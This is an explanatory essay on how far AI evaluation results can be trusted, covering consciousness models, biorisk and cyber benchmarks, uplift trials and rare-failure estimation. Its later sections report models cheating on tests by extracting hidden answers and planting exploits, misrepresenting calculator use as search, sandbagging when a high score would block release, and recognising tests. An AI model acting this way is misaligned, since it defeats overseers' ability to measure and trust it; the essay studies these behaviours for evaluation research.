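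*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) notes that such checklists assume computational functionalism, the view that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, whatever physical system carries it out. Some theorists think a living body is necessary. If they are right, an AI system could have every property on the list and experience nothing.

The Digital Consciousness Model, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, includes both views and does give probabilities. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) describes its 206 indicators, such as whether a system uses words like "I" appropriately, solves unfamiliar visual puzzles or is made of carbon-based molecules. The indicators are evidence for 20 broader features, such as attention and intelligence, which are in turn evidence for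 or against consciousness.

How strong that evidence is depends on the theory, so the researchers ran the model separately for 13 "stances". Some are scientific theories, and others are informal views, such as that a system is probably conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person. The overall result is an average across the stances, weighted by how plausible 13 consciousness experts found each one:

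| System | Probability of consciousness |
|---|---|
| Humans | 85% |
| Chickens | 49% |
| Large language models from 2024 | 8% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 0.6% |

### Where the 8 percent comes from

Every system in the table started with the same probability of one in six. Shiller and colleagues don't claim that this is correct. They chose it partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see. The evidence then lowered the odds for language models from 1/5 to about 0.087, which implies a likelihood ratio of 0.43. With that ratio, other starting points give very different answers:

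| Starting probability | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 5% |
| One in six | 8% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 90% | about 80% |

These figures are approximate because the model averages across stances and the ratio can shift with the starting probability. For humans, the same calculation starting from 50 percent gives 97 percent, while the model itself gives 95 percent.

The likelihood ratio also rests on judgement. Nobody can count how many conscious and unconscious systems have a feature, so the researchers read the literature, consulted specialists and gave each link a label, such as "moderate" or "strong" support. Before further adjustments, they took moderate support to mean that a feature is 3 times as common in conscious systems as in unconscious ones, strong support to mean 8 times and overwhelming support to mean 50 times.

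A second set of labels describes how rare the feature is among unconscious systems, and it can matter more than the first. If half of unconscious systems have a feature, conscious ones can't have it more than twice as often, so finding it can at most double the odds that a system is conscious, however strongly a theory links the feature to consciousness. When the researchers used fewer labels, the results pointed in the same direction, but the extreme ones became much more moderate.

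Each system's answers on the 206 indicators came from very few people. Sixteen experts supplied answers for language models, but only six of them covered the full list. Two experts supplied answers for chickens, and the researchers themselves supplied those for humans and ELIZA.

The choice of theory makes a larger difference than any of this. The probability for language models is 57 percent under the stance that equates consciousness with complex thinking and 2 percent under the stance that relies on similarity to living organisms. These correspond to likelihood ratios of about 6.6 and 0.1, so the same facts are fairly good evidence of consciousness on one view and strong evidence against it on the other. Weighting the stances equally gives 8 percent overall, but few people who hold one of these theories would accept that average as their own estimate.

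Chandaria and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different model. They sorted theories by the level at which each theory locates consciousness, from outward behaviour and computation down to the workings of a living organism in its environment. The probability that current language models are conscious ranges from below 1 percent to roughly 80 percent, depending on how someone reads the evidence and how much weight they give each level. They say this range shows how sensitive the result is to assumptions, and that nobody should treat it as an established range for the true probability.

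### Arguments over the numbers

Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that language models have an 8 percent chance of being conscious. They tentatively stand by their comparisons, in which the evidence counts against consciousness in the 2024 models, though much less strongly than in ELIZA, and favours it in chickens. These results mostly hold when the starting probability changes. They also argue that companies and governments will have to decide how to treat AI systems before scientists agree about consciousness. Both groups see an advantage in making assumptions explicit, because people can then see whether they disagree about what a system does or about what consciousness requires.

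The comparisons still depend on the judged likelihoods, and nobody can check whether they are calibrated. Mathematically, the Digital Consciousness Model resembles a latent class model with a hidden yes-or-no property that produces visible signs. But its creators chose most of the error rates, whereas a latent class model estimates them from the results of many cases. Four kinds of system are far too few to estimate them. Consciousness may also not be a yes-or-no property, since some philosophers think it comes in degrees.

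Lacking a reference standard, the researchers checked that the model produces sensible results for familiar cases. It rates humans highly and ELIZA very low, and Chandaria and colleagues' model passes a similar check with a human and a thermostat. These checks could expose a badly broken model. But they use the easiest possible cases, as did the hospital study that compared patients with clear-cut infections to orthopaedic patients, so a model could pass them and still be wrong about all the cases between these extremes.

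Overlapping indicators are another problem. The list includes both "Self-Representation" and "Self-Representations", which have nearly identical definitions, and the model treats its indicators as separate pieces of evidence. Shiller and colleagues acknowledge the risk of double-counting but think it is smaller than it looks, because related indicators often affect the result only through a feature they share.

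Schmon's point about training also applies here. If a newly discovered species used the word "I" appropriately, that might be good evidence of a self. But language models learn from text by people who say "I" all the time, so they would probably use the word correctly whether or not they were conscious. Shiller and colleagues recognise that human-like behaviour in language models may need a different explanation, but their own model uses the same likelihoods for every kind of system.

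The indicators may also fail to separate consciousness from intelligence, much as BBQ fails to separate bias from reasoning. Chandaria and colleagues report that the indicators in their framework overlap closely with what a system needs for general intelligence. They suggest that, on some theories, more capable AI systems may therefore be stronger candidates for consciousness. But the indicators may instead mainly detect intelligence, in which case a new language model could receive a higher probability of consciousness only because it is better at solving puzzles.

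## Does a high score on a dangerous-capability test show that an AI model is dangerous?

Researchers can test whether a language model helps people do something harmful by giving one group the model and another group only the internet, then comparing how well the groups do. The difference is called uplift. Such studies are slow, so AI companies rely heavily on dangerous-capability evaluations that test the model alone, often by asking it questions. Concluding from a high score that the model is dangerous therefore means assuming several things the test didn't measure, including whether people do better with the model than with only the internet.

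### From a right answer to an attack

In biology, there are four links between a good score and a disaster:

| Link | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| The model answers hard questions | Many models, on several benchmarks |
| It can guide practical work | Some, mostly through tasks on a computer |
| Novices succeed more often with it | One large laboratory trial and a few small pilots |
| Someone carries out an attack they otherwise couldn't | Nothing directly, only forecasts |

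An attack requires every step to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 50 percent chance of finding the right instructions, a 5 percent chance of carrying them out in a laboratory, and a 10 percent chance of managing everything else, such as getting the materials. His overall chance is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25 percent. A model that always gives the right instructions can only double that, to 0.5 percent. If it also raises his chance in the laboratory to 20 percent, his overall chance is 2 percent, eight times the original. A test of the model's answers can't distinguish these two cases.

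*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the early evidence and found that the studies were often speculative or limited in their methods. Since then, researchers have learned a lot about the first link but less about the others.

### What models score in virology

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment has gone wrong, but leaves out overtly hazardous material. When Götting and colleagues introduced it in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, notes that o3 beat 94 percent of the experts.

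Those scores are now out of date. SecureBio, which maintains the test, gave it to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model scored 52.0 percent, higher than any of the experts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports a score of about 54 percent for the model that OpenAI released to selected organisations that June.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also do well. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them on a revised version of the test, using only the 107 questions that don't need images. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4 percent, against 21.1 percent for experts. The questions were different from those given to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the two models' scores don't show which is better at virology.

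The scoring rule may exaggerate the gap between models and experts. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Suppose every question has six statements and errors are independent. An expert who judges 78 percent of statements correctly would get 0.78⁶, or about 23 percent, of the questions right. A model that judges 90 percent correctly would get 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent, which is more than twice the expert's score. The 12-point difference in accuracy on individual statements is still a real advantage, especially in laboratory work, where one mistake can ruin an experiment.

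Choosing a cut-off for "dangerous" is also hard. Nearly every model now passes the obvious one, the experts' score. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially worrying, all 13 open-weight models scored between 48 and 61 percent, above the expert reference of 31 percent. If some of these models are dangerous and others are not, that cut-off doesn't separate them. A higher one might, but there is no reference standard to check it against.

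Reflection AI's model, Beam, came first on the pathogen test with 61 percent. The company still rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that it does not materially increase the threat compared with similar open-weight models. This may well be true, since four other models scored 60 percent or more. But the rating describes how much risk Beam adds, not how dangerous it is. If every company compares its new model with its competitors' latest models, each release can be rated as adding almost no risk while the total risk keeps growing.

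### Leaked answers, cheating and lenient grading

A high score can also overstate how well a model answers new questions. One cause is leakage, where test questions and their answers end up in the training data. If a model can work out half the answers and has memorised a random fifth of the test, it will score 60 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) on the test but 50 percent on new questions of the same difficulty.

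A model can also pass a test by using a shortcut, without having the ability the test is meant to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

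METR was trying to measure the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
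| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

None of the three ways to score cheating is clearly right. Counting it as success gives the model credit for software it didn't write. Counting it as failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, but it may have cheated because that was easier. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors on software and research tasks.

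A model that cheats by breaking into the testing system to find the answers may be less able at the set task than its score suggests, but it has shown that it has some skill at breaking into systems and will sometimes use it. Both the skill and the tendency to use it could also be dangerous, and a time horizon measures neither.

Lenient grading is a problem for tests with free-form answers. On World-Class Biology, a test of rare expert knowledge, Reflection AI used a jury of three AI models to grade the answers by majority vote. All three were among the 13 models being compared, so they helped grade their own answers. Beam scored 37.9 percent. If the jury accepted every right answer and also a tenth of the wrong ones, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a true score of (0.379 − 0.1)/0.9 = 31 percent. That is still more than twice the 14 percent that Reflection AI reports for biologists with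 doctorates. Grading errors of this size would matter when comparing models with similar scores, but they wouldn't change the conclusion that the models answer such questions better than most experts.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The evidence that these answers help people is more mixed. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices did eight sets of biology tasks on a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review also reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. But a user has to be able to follow the guidance, and laboratory work takes practical skills that are hard to learn from text.

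*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on laboratory tasks without instructions or human help. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease. Together they resemble the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

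| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |

The nine successes in the first row are too few to be much evidence that AI doesn't help. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have done better than the other. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

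The likelihood ratio shows how weak the evidence is. If AI made no difference, each of the nine people who finished was about equally likely to come from either group. If AI doubled the success rate, each had about a two in three chance of coming from the AI group. The chance that exactly four of the nine would come from the AI group is then:

| True effect of AI on the success rate | Chance of this result |
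|---|---|
| No effect | 25% |
| Doubles it | 10% |
| Quadruples it | 1.7% |

The result is about 2.4 times as likely if AI had no effect as if it doubled the success rate. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely beforehand should still give the doubling a 29 percent chance. But the result is about 15 times as likely if AI had no effect as if it quadrupled the success rate, so the trial is fairly strong evidence against an effect that large.

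Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, which included measuring small volumes of liquid and quantifying RNA. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5 percent. This suggests a modest benefit, but they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and "helps at all" includes improvements far too small to matter for security. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

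The trial neither shows uplift nor rules it out. Hong and colleagues expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and they recruited enough people to detect a difference of that size. With the success rates they observed, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them.

Models that beat virologists on a virology test may have helped novices so little for several reasons. The test questions use an expert's vocabulary, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling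 cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

The trial is also limited by its timing, in mid-2025. Participants started with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only for about the last two weeks. The result provides little evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, or about what people can do after a year of practice with AI.

This trial is the closest thing the virology test has to a reference standard. If mid-2025 models gave novices no uplift, o3's score was a false positive for that kind of danger. But the trial can't rule out some uplift, and even if it could, one group of models that people used together would not be enough to calculate a false positive rate.

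### Asking forecasters about epidemics

Nobody can run a trial of the last link, so researchers have asked experts to estimate it. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records. It asked them for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain capabilities. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

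In odds, that is a likelihood ratio of about 5. Part of this increase in the forecast risk of an epidemic could reflect later models, rather than the one that took the test. The question assumed that AI would match the virologists by early 2026, and most participants didn't expect this until after 2030. Someone asked to imagine it happening so early might reasonably infer that AI was advancing quickly in general, and that the models of 2028 would be much more capable still.

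For any one forecaster, the two figures also have to fit together:

0.3% = chance of the capability × 1.5% + chance of no capability × risk without it

This can hold only if she thinks the capability has at most a 20 percent chance of arriving in time. Once she learns that it has arrived, her forecast should rise to 1.5 percent. The capability had already arrived, since o3 matched the top virologists by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study.

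A later survey gives some idea of whether people updated this way. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 forecasters and experts some months after o3's result. They asked about a slightly broader kind of outbreak, one that causes either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3 percent. This is a reason not to treat 1.5 percent as the current expert estimate just because AI has met the condition. It doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because the participants were not the same group and some may not have heard about o3.

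The participants also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. In the later survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high. After they learned the results of the novice trial and saw each other's forecasts, the range became much narrower and the median fell to 0.2 percent. They may have converged because they learned something useful, or because they copied one another.

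### From hacking puzzles to malware

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried a more detailed approach for cyberattacks. They divided an attack on a large company into steps, from the number of criminal groups to the financial damage, and studied one step, whether a group succeeds in creating and deploying malware. Professional forecasters had estimated a 25 percent chance of success without AI.

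The researchers then showed cybersecurity experts puzzles from a benchmark called Cybench, which records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if this were the hardest puzzle their AI model could solve. The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per puzzle to write down an estimate, discuss it and revise it.

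The groups came to very different conclusions. These are the average final estimates of the five experts who have an estimate recorded for each of these puzzles:

| Time taken by the fastest human team | Group A (3 experts) | Group B (2 experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

For the last puzzle, group A's estimate implies a likelihood ratio of about 4 and group B's one of about 1.5. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve such a puzzle would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real malware development involves many messy, connected problems, and that solving an isolated puzzle shows little about whether a model can handle them. The groups disagreed about whether the puzzles measure the right thing (construct validity), so more precise benchmark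 scores wouldn't settle the disagreement.

There were too few experts to take the averages very seriously. Some participants said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty made them feel they should raise their estimate each time. But the exercise showed what the experts disagreed about, which a single risk figure would have hidden.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a more thorough version, in which experts estimate many steps at five levels of capability, give a confidence interval for each estimate and have more time to think. This should reduce careless mistakes, but multiplying many estimates can magnify a shared bias. If experts overestimate each of ten factors by 50%, the product will be about 58 times its correct value (1.5¹⁰).

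### How anyone could check the forecasts

Waiting for epidemics won't show which forecast was right. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97 percent if the annual risk is 0.3 percent and 86 percent if it is 1.5 percent, so a decade without one would favour the lower figure by a likelihood ratio of only 1.13. Reaching a ratio of 10 would take about 190 years without such an epidemic, which is too long to help anyone assess the models of 2025.

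It is much easier to check forecasts about the links in between. Before the results of the novice trial were known, Parry and colleagues asked their participants to predict them:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all participants | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

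Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions. The virologists knew the most about the laboratory work but did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard that work is for a beginner. One trial isn't strong evidence about which group to trust in general.

Participants in the earlier survey expected AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists on a test, while those in the later survey expected AI to help novices much more than it did. The step from test performance to practical help seems especially hard to judge, which is a good reason to be sceptical of any expert who infers a risk of attack directly from a score.

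More trials would help most. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, along with several kinds of test that don't share the same weaknesses. If researchers recorded forecasts before each trial, they could learn which experts are calibrated on the observable links. But an expert who forecasts laboratory success well may still forecast terrorism badly, because terrorism also depends on how many people want to commit it and whether the police catch them.

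### Why high scores still deserve attention

A high score still removes one reason to think a model is safe. A model that couldn't answer the questions would probably be of little use to someone trying to make a pathogen, so when models began to beat the experts, companies lost one of their main arguments that their models were safe.

The trial may also understate the danger. It measured what novices could do with models that were new to them, and others may later build tools that make the same models easier to use. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. A malicious biology student may therefore be more dangerous than Hong and colleagues' results for novices suggest.

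The size of the possible harm also matters. If a capability raised the annual risk of an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, it would add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. The forecast behind this figure is uncertain, but even a tenth of that increase would add at least 120 expected deaths a year. A government would normally take a risk of that size seriously without waiting for proof.

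Precautions may be fairly effective, too. In Williams and colleagues' survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These figures are again only expert judgements.

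The best argument for using benchmark scores is probably that trials are slow. A team of four spent more than a year setting up the novice trial, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. In its post on the trial, METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using benchmarks in between. It also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good safeguards take months to build.

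A high score on a dangerous-capability test is a reason to take precautions and run a better test, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. A police officer should treat a failed roadside test the same way. This approach works as long as someone runs the better test and the company can still act on the result. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards later. Once it has published a model's weights, it can't take back the copies that people have downloaded, so the better test for an open-weight model has to come before the release.

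## Does a low or clean score show that the capability or tendency is absent?

A capability is what an AI model can do, and a tendency is what it will do in the situations it meets, so a model can have a capability without tending to use it. A low test score suggests that the model lacks a capability, such as finding security flaws in software. A clean score, meaning that the model did nothing wrong in any trial, suggests that it lacks a tendency, such as deceiving its users.

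One genuine success is enough to prove a capability, so a claim that a model lacks it depends on how hard the testers tried to get a success. A tendency may be rare or appear only in certain situations, so a claim that it is absent depends on how many trials the testers ran, how closely those trials resembled real use, and whether the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

### What 300 clean trials rule out

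Suppose a developer gives a model 300 independent tasks and it never deceives the user. If the true rate of deception is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1 percent, or 10,000 deceptions in a million uses. The true number may be zero, but the trials can't rule out 10,000. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need three million clean trials.

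The 5 percent is the chance of a clean result if the rate is 1 percent. Reading it as the chance that the rate is 1 percent or more would be the confusion of the inverse again. Suppose the rate must be either 1 percent or zero. After a clean result, someone who had thought these equally likely should give the 1 percent rate a probability of about 5 percent. Someone who had been 90 percent sure that the rate was 1 percent should still give it a probability of 31 percent.

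The trials also have to be independent. If the developer ran 30 tasks ten times each, and whether the model deceives depends entirely on the task, there were effectively only 30 trials and the bound is almost 10 percent. If the grader misses half of all deceptions, the bound doubles.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a small number of trials can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models and used another model to judge the answers. They first took one answer per request, then 10,000:

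| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the harmful answers in the last column may be the judge's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63 percent of the requests even for a perfectly safe model. But for Olmo-3-7B it flagged an answer to only 18 percent of the requests, so its rate of wrongly flagging harmless answers from that model can't have been much above 2 in 100,000. If it was about as reliable on the other models, most of the 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B comes from answers that were actually harmful.

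A person who asks once will rarely get one of these answers. But as Angell and colleagues point out, a model that gives a harmful answer once in a million queries will do so about once a day if it gets a million queries a day.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Direct sampling soon becomes impractical as the probability gets smaller. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and ruling out the lowest of these would take a clean sample of about three billion answers.

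In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that the model would misbehave on each test request, rather than recording only whether it did. This gives more information per request, because the probability can be above zero even if every observed answer was fine. They then extrapolate from the riskiest requests, using the rule that each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor.

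Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest 1 in 100 have at least a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will have about a 1 in 460 chance and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. Even if nothing went wrong in the test, the developer would have good reason to expect trouble at that scale.

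Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Their forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. The average error across all the forecasts was a factor of about 50, because some misses were much larger than a factor of ten. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

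The method relies on the ten riskiest requests in the test, so an unlucky sample can make its estimate inaccurate. The researchers also checked it only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. A developer who used 1,000 requests to predict the results for a billion would be extrapolating to a million times the size of the test.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. They wanted to know how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive answers. Suppose they keep the tenth of prompts that give the longest answers, generate more prompts like those, keep the top tenth again, and so on for four rounds. If 30 percent of the last set of prompts give answers over the limit, the estimate is:

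0.1⁴ × 0.3 = 3 in 100,000

This takes hundreds of prompts instead of hundreds of thousands. But the researchers generated the prompts as strings of words from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates changed substantially when they used a different model to generate them. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

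### When the test cases differ from real use

The 3/n bound has the same limitation, because it covers only cases like the ones in the test. Suppose all 300 clean trials were routine office tasks, but in real use 5 percent of tasks go wrong in a way the model would have to admit, and it lies about 40 percent of those. Its overall rate of deception is then 2 percent, twice the 1 percent upper bound, and testing more office tasks would not reveal it. Even small differences from the test cases can matter. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

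The obvious remedy is to test on real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removes the last reply and has the new model write its own. It uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will reply badly after release, and can check the forecast then.

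OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts of the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, along with similar forecasts made after the fact for earlier models. According to the company's summary, the median error was a factor of 1.5. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor was about as accurate overall. The simulation-based forecasts were better mainly where the rate changed a good deal, beating the simpler forecast in 8 of 11 such cases.

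The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from technical differences between the simulation and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. So even tests on real conversations can give a misleadingly clean result if the software around the model differs from the real product's.

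They also can't detect very rare failures. OpenAI puts the practical limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. On a service that handles a billion conversations, it would happen about 100 times.

### Looking for a capability and not finding it

When a test looks for a capability, the main problem is usually how well the testers searched for it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can show the least a model can do, but not the most. Their best example is a cybersecurity benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of software flaws of one type. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better way of working through the problem, it exploited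 71 percent of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

A low score can result from under-elicitation, meaning that the testers did not bring out the model's best performance. A negative result can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change, because people keep finding better ways to use the model.

A failed search can be strong evidence that a capability is absent, so Barnett and Thiergart go too far if they mean that it never is. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the search was to succeed if the capability was present. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance before testing that a model has some capability, and that a model without it always fails the test. If the testers' methods would bring out the capability 90 percent of the time, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, and the probability drops to 4 percent. If their methods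 would work 40 percent of the time, the ratio is 0.6, and the probability drops only to 20 percent.

The quality of the elicitation determines the test's sensitivity, which testers rarely know. They could estimate it by testing models that have a known capability but don't readily show it, and counting how often they find the capability.

Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) lists what must be true for a low score to support a claim that a model is not dangerous. The testers must have thought of all the important ways the model could cause harm. The ability to do the test tasks must also be necessary for the dangerous ones, so that a model that fails the test would fail at those too. A low virology score would be weak evidence of safety if the model could help an attacker in some way that required no virology.

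These assumptions are easier to defend when the worry is that people will misuse the model, because testers then only need to be better than attackers at getting results out of it. Testers may also have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training, though attackers can catch up if the developer publishes the model's weights. If the worry is instead that the model will cause harm on its own, testers have to find everything it can do, including things they might not think to try.

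A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In a test described in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), researchers told the company's o3 model that a high score would stop its release. A version from partway through training deliberately did badly in 1.7 percent of samples, and the released version did so in 10.8 percent.

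At that rate, a developer who repeats the test will mostly see the model's real ability. A model that underperformed every time would be much harder to catch. Failing questions that far weaker models get right would expose it, in the same way that validity tests for feigned impairment expose some claimants. But a model that failed only the hard questions would look like one that couldn't answer them.

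### How much a clean pass is worth

Testing for a tendency has a similar problem, because a model may behave well only during the test. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a tendency to deceive, and that 98 percent of models without the tendency pass a certain test. (The other 2 percent fail for innocent reasons, such as misunderstanding the task.) If a model with the tendency would pass 20 percent of the time:

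- likelihood ratio of a pass = 0.20/0.98 = 0.20
- odds after = 0.10/0.90 × 0.20 = 0.023
- probability = 0.023/1.023 = 2.2 percent

Now suppose that a model with the tendency usually recognises the test and so passes 90 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.98 = 0.92, and the probability barely moves:

| | Model doesn't recognise the test | Model recognises the test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing despite the tendency | 20% | 90% |
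| Probability of the tendency after a pass | 2.2% | 9.3% |
| Probability of the tendency after a fail | 82% | 36% |

The developer sees the same pass in both cases. A fail is still fairly informative even if the model usually recognises the test, so it makes sense to run such tests. But ten passes may provide little more evidence than one, because a model that can recognise one of the tests can probably recognise the others.

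### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers can look for it in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. One part of o3's training was meant only to make the model more capable and did not use tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). During that part, the share of samples in which o3 wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also report that this kind of reasoning affected how often o3 misbehaved.

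The figure could understate the problem, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Williams and colleagues measured the ability directly by giving GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. They also counted how often it had mentioned the possibility of an alignment test without being asked:

| | Standard tests | Real conversations |
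|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 98.9 to 100% | 5.4% |
| Mentioned an alignment test unprompted | 1.2 to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

If a model behaved well only in conversations it would classify as tests, it would pass nearly every standard test and could still misbehave in about 95 percent of real conversations. Nothing in the study suggests that GPT-5.2 does this. The first row shows that it can tell tests from real conversations when asked, and the second shows that it raises the subject much less often unprompted. The tests were also easy to recognize, since many looked like exams or asked for a file called "solution".

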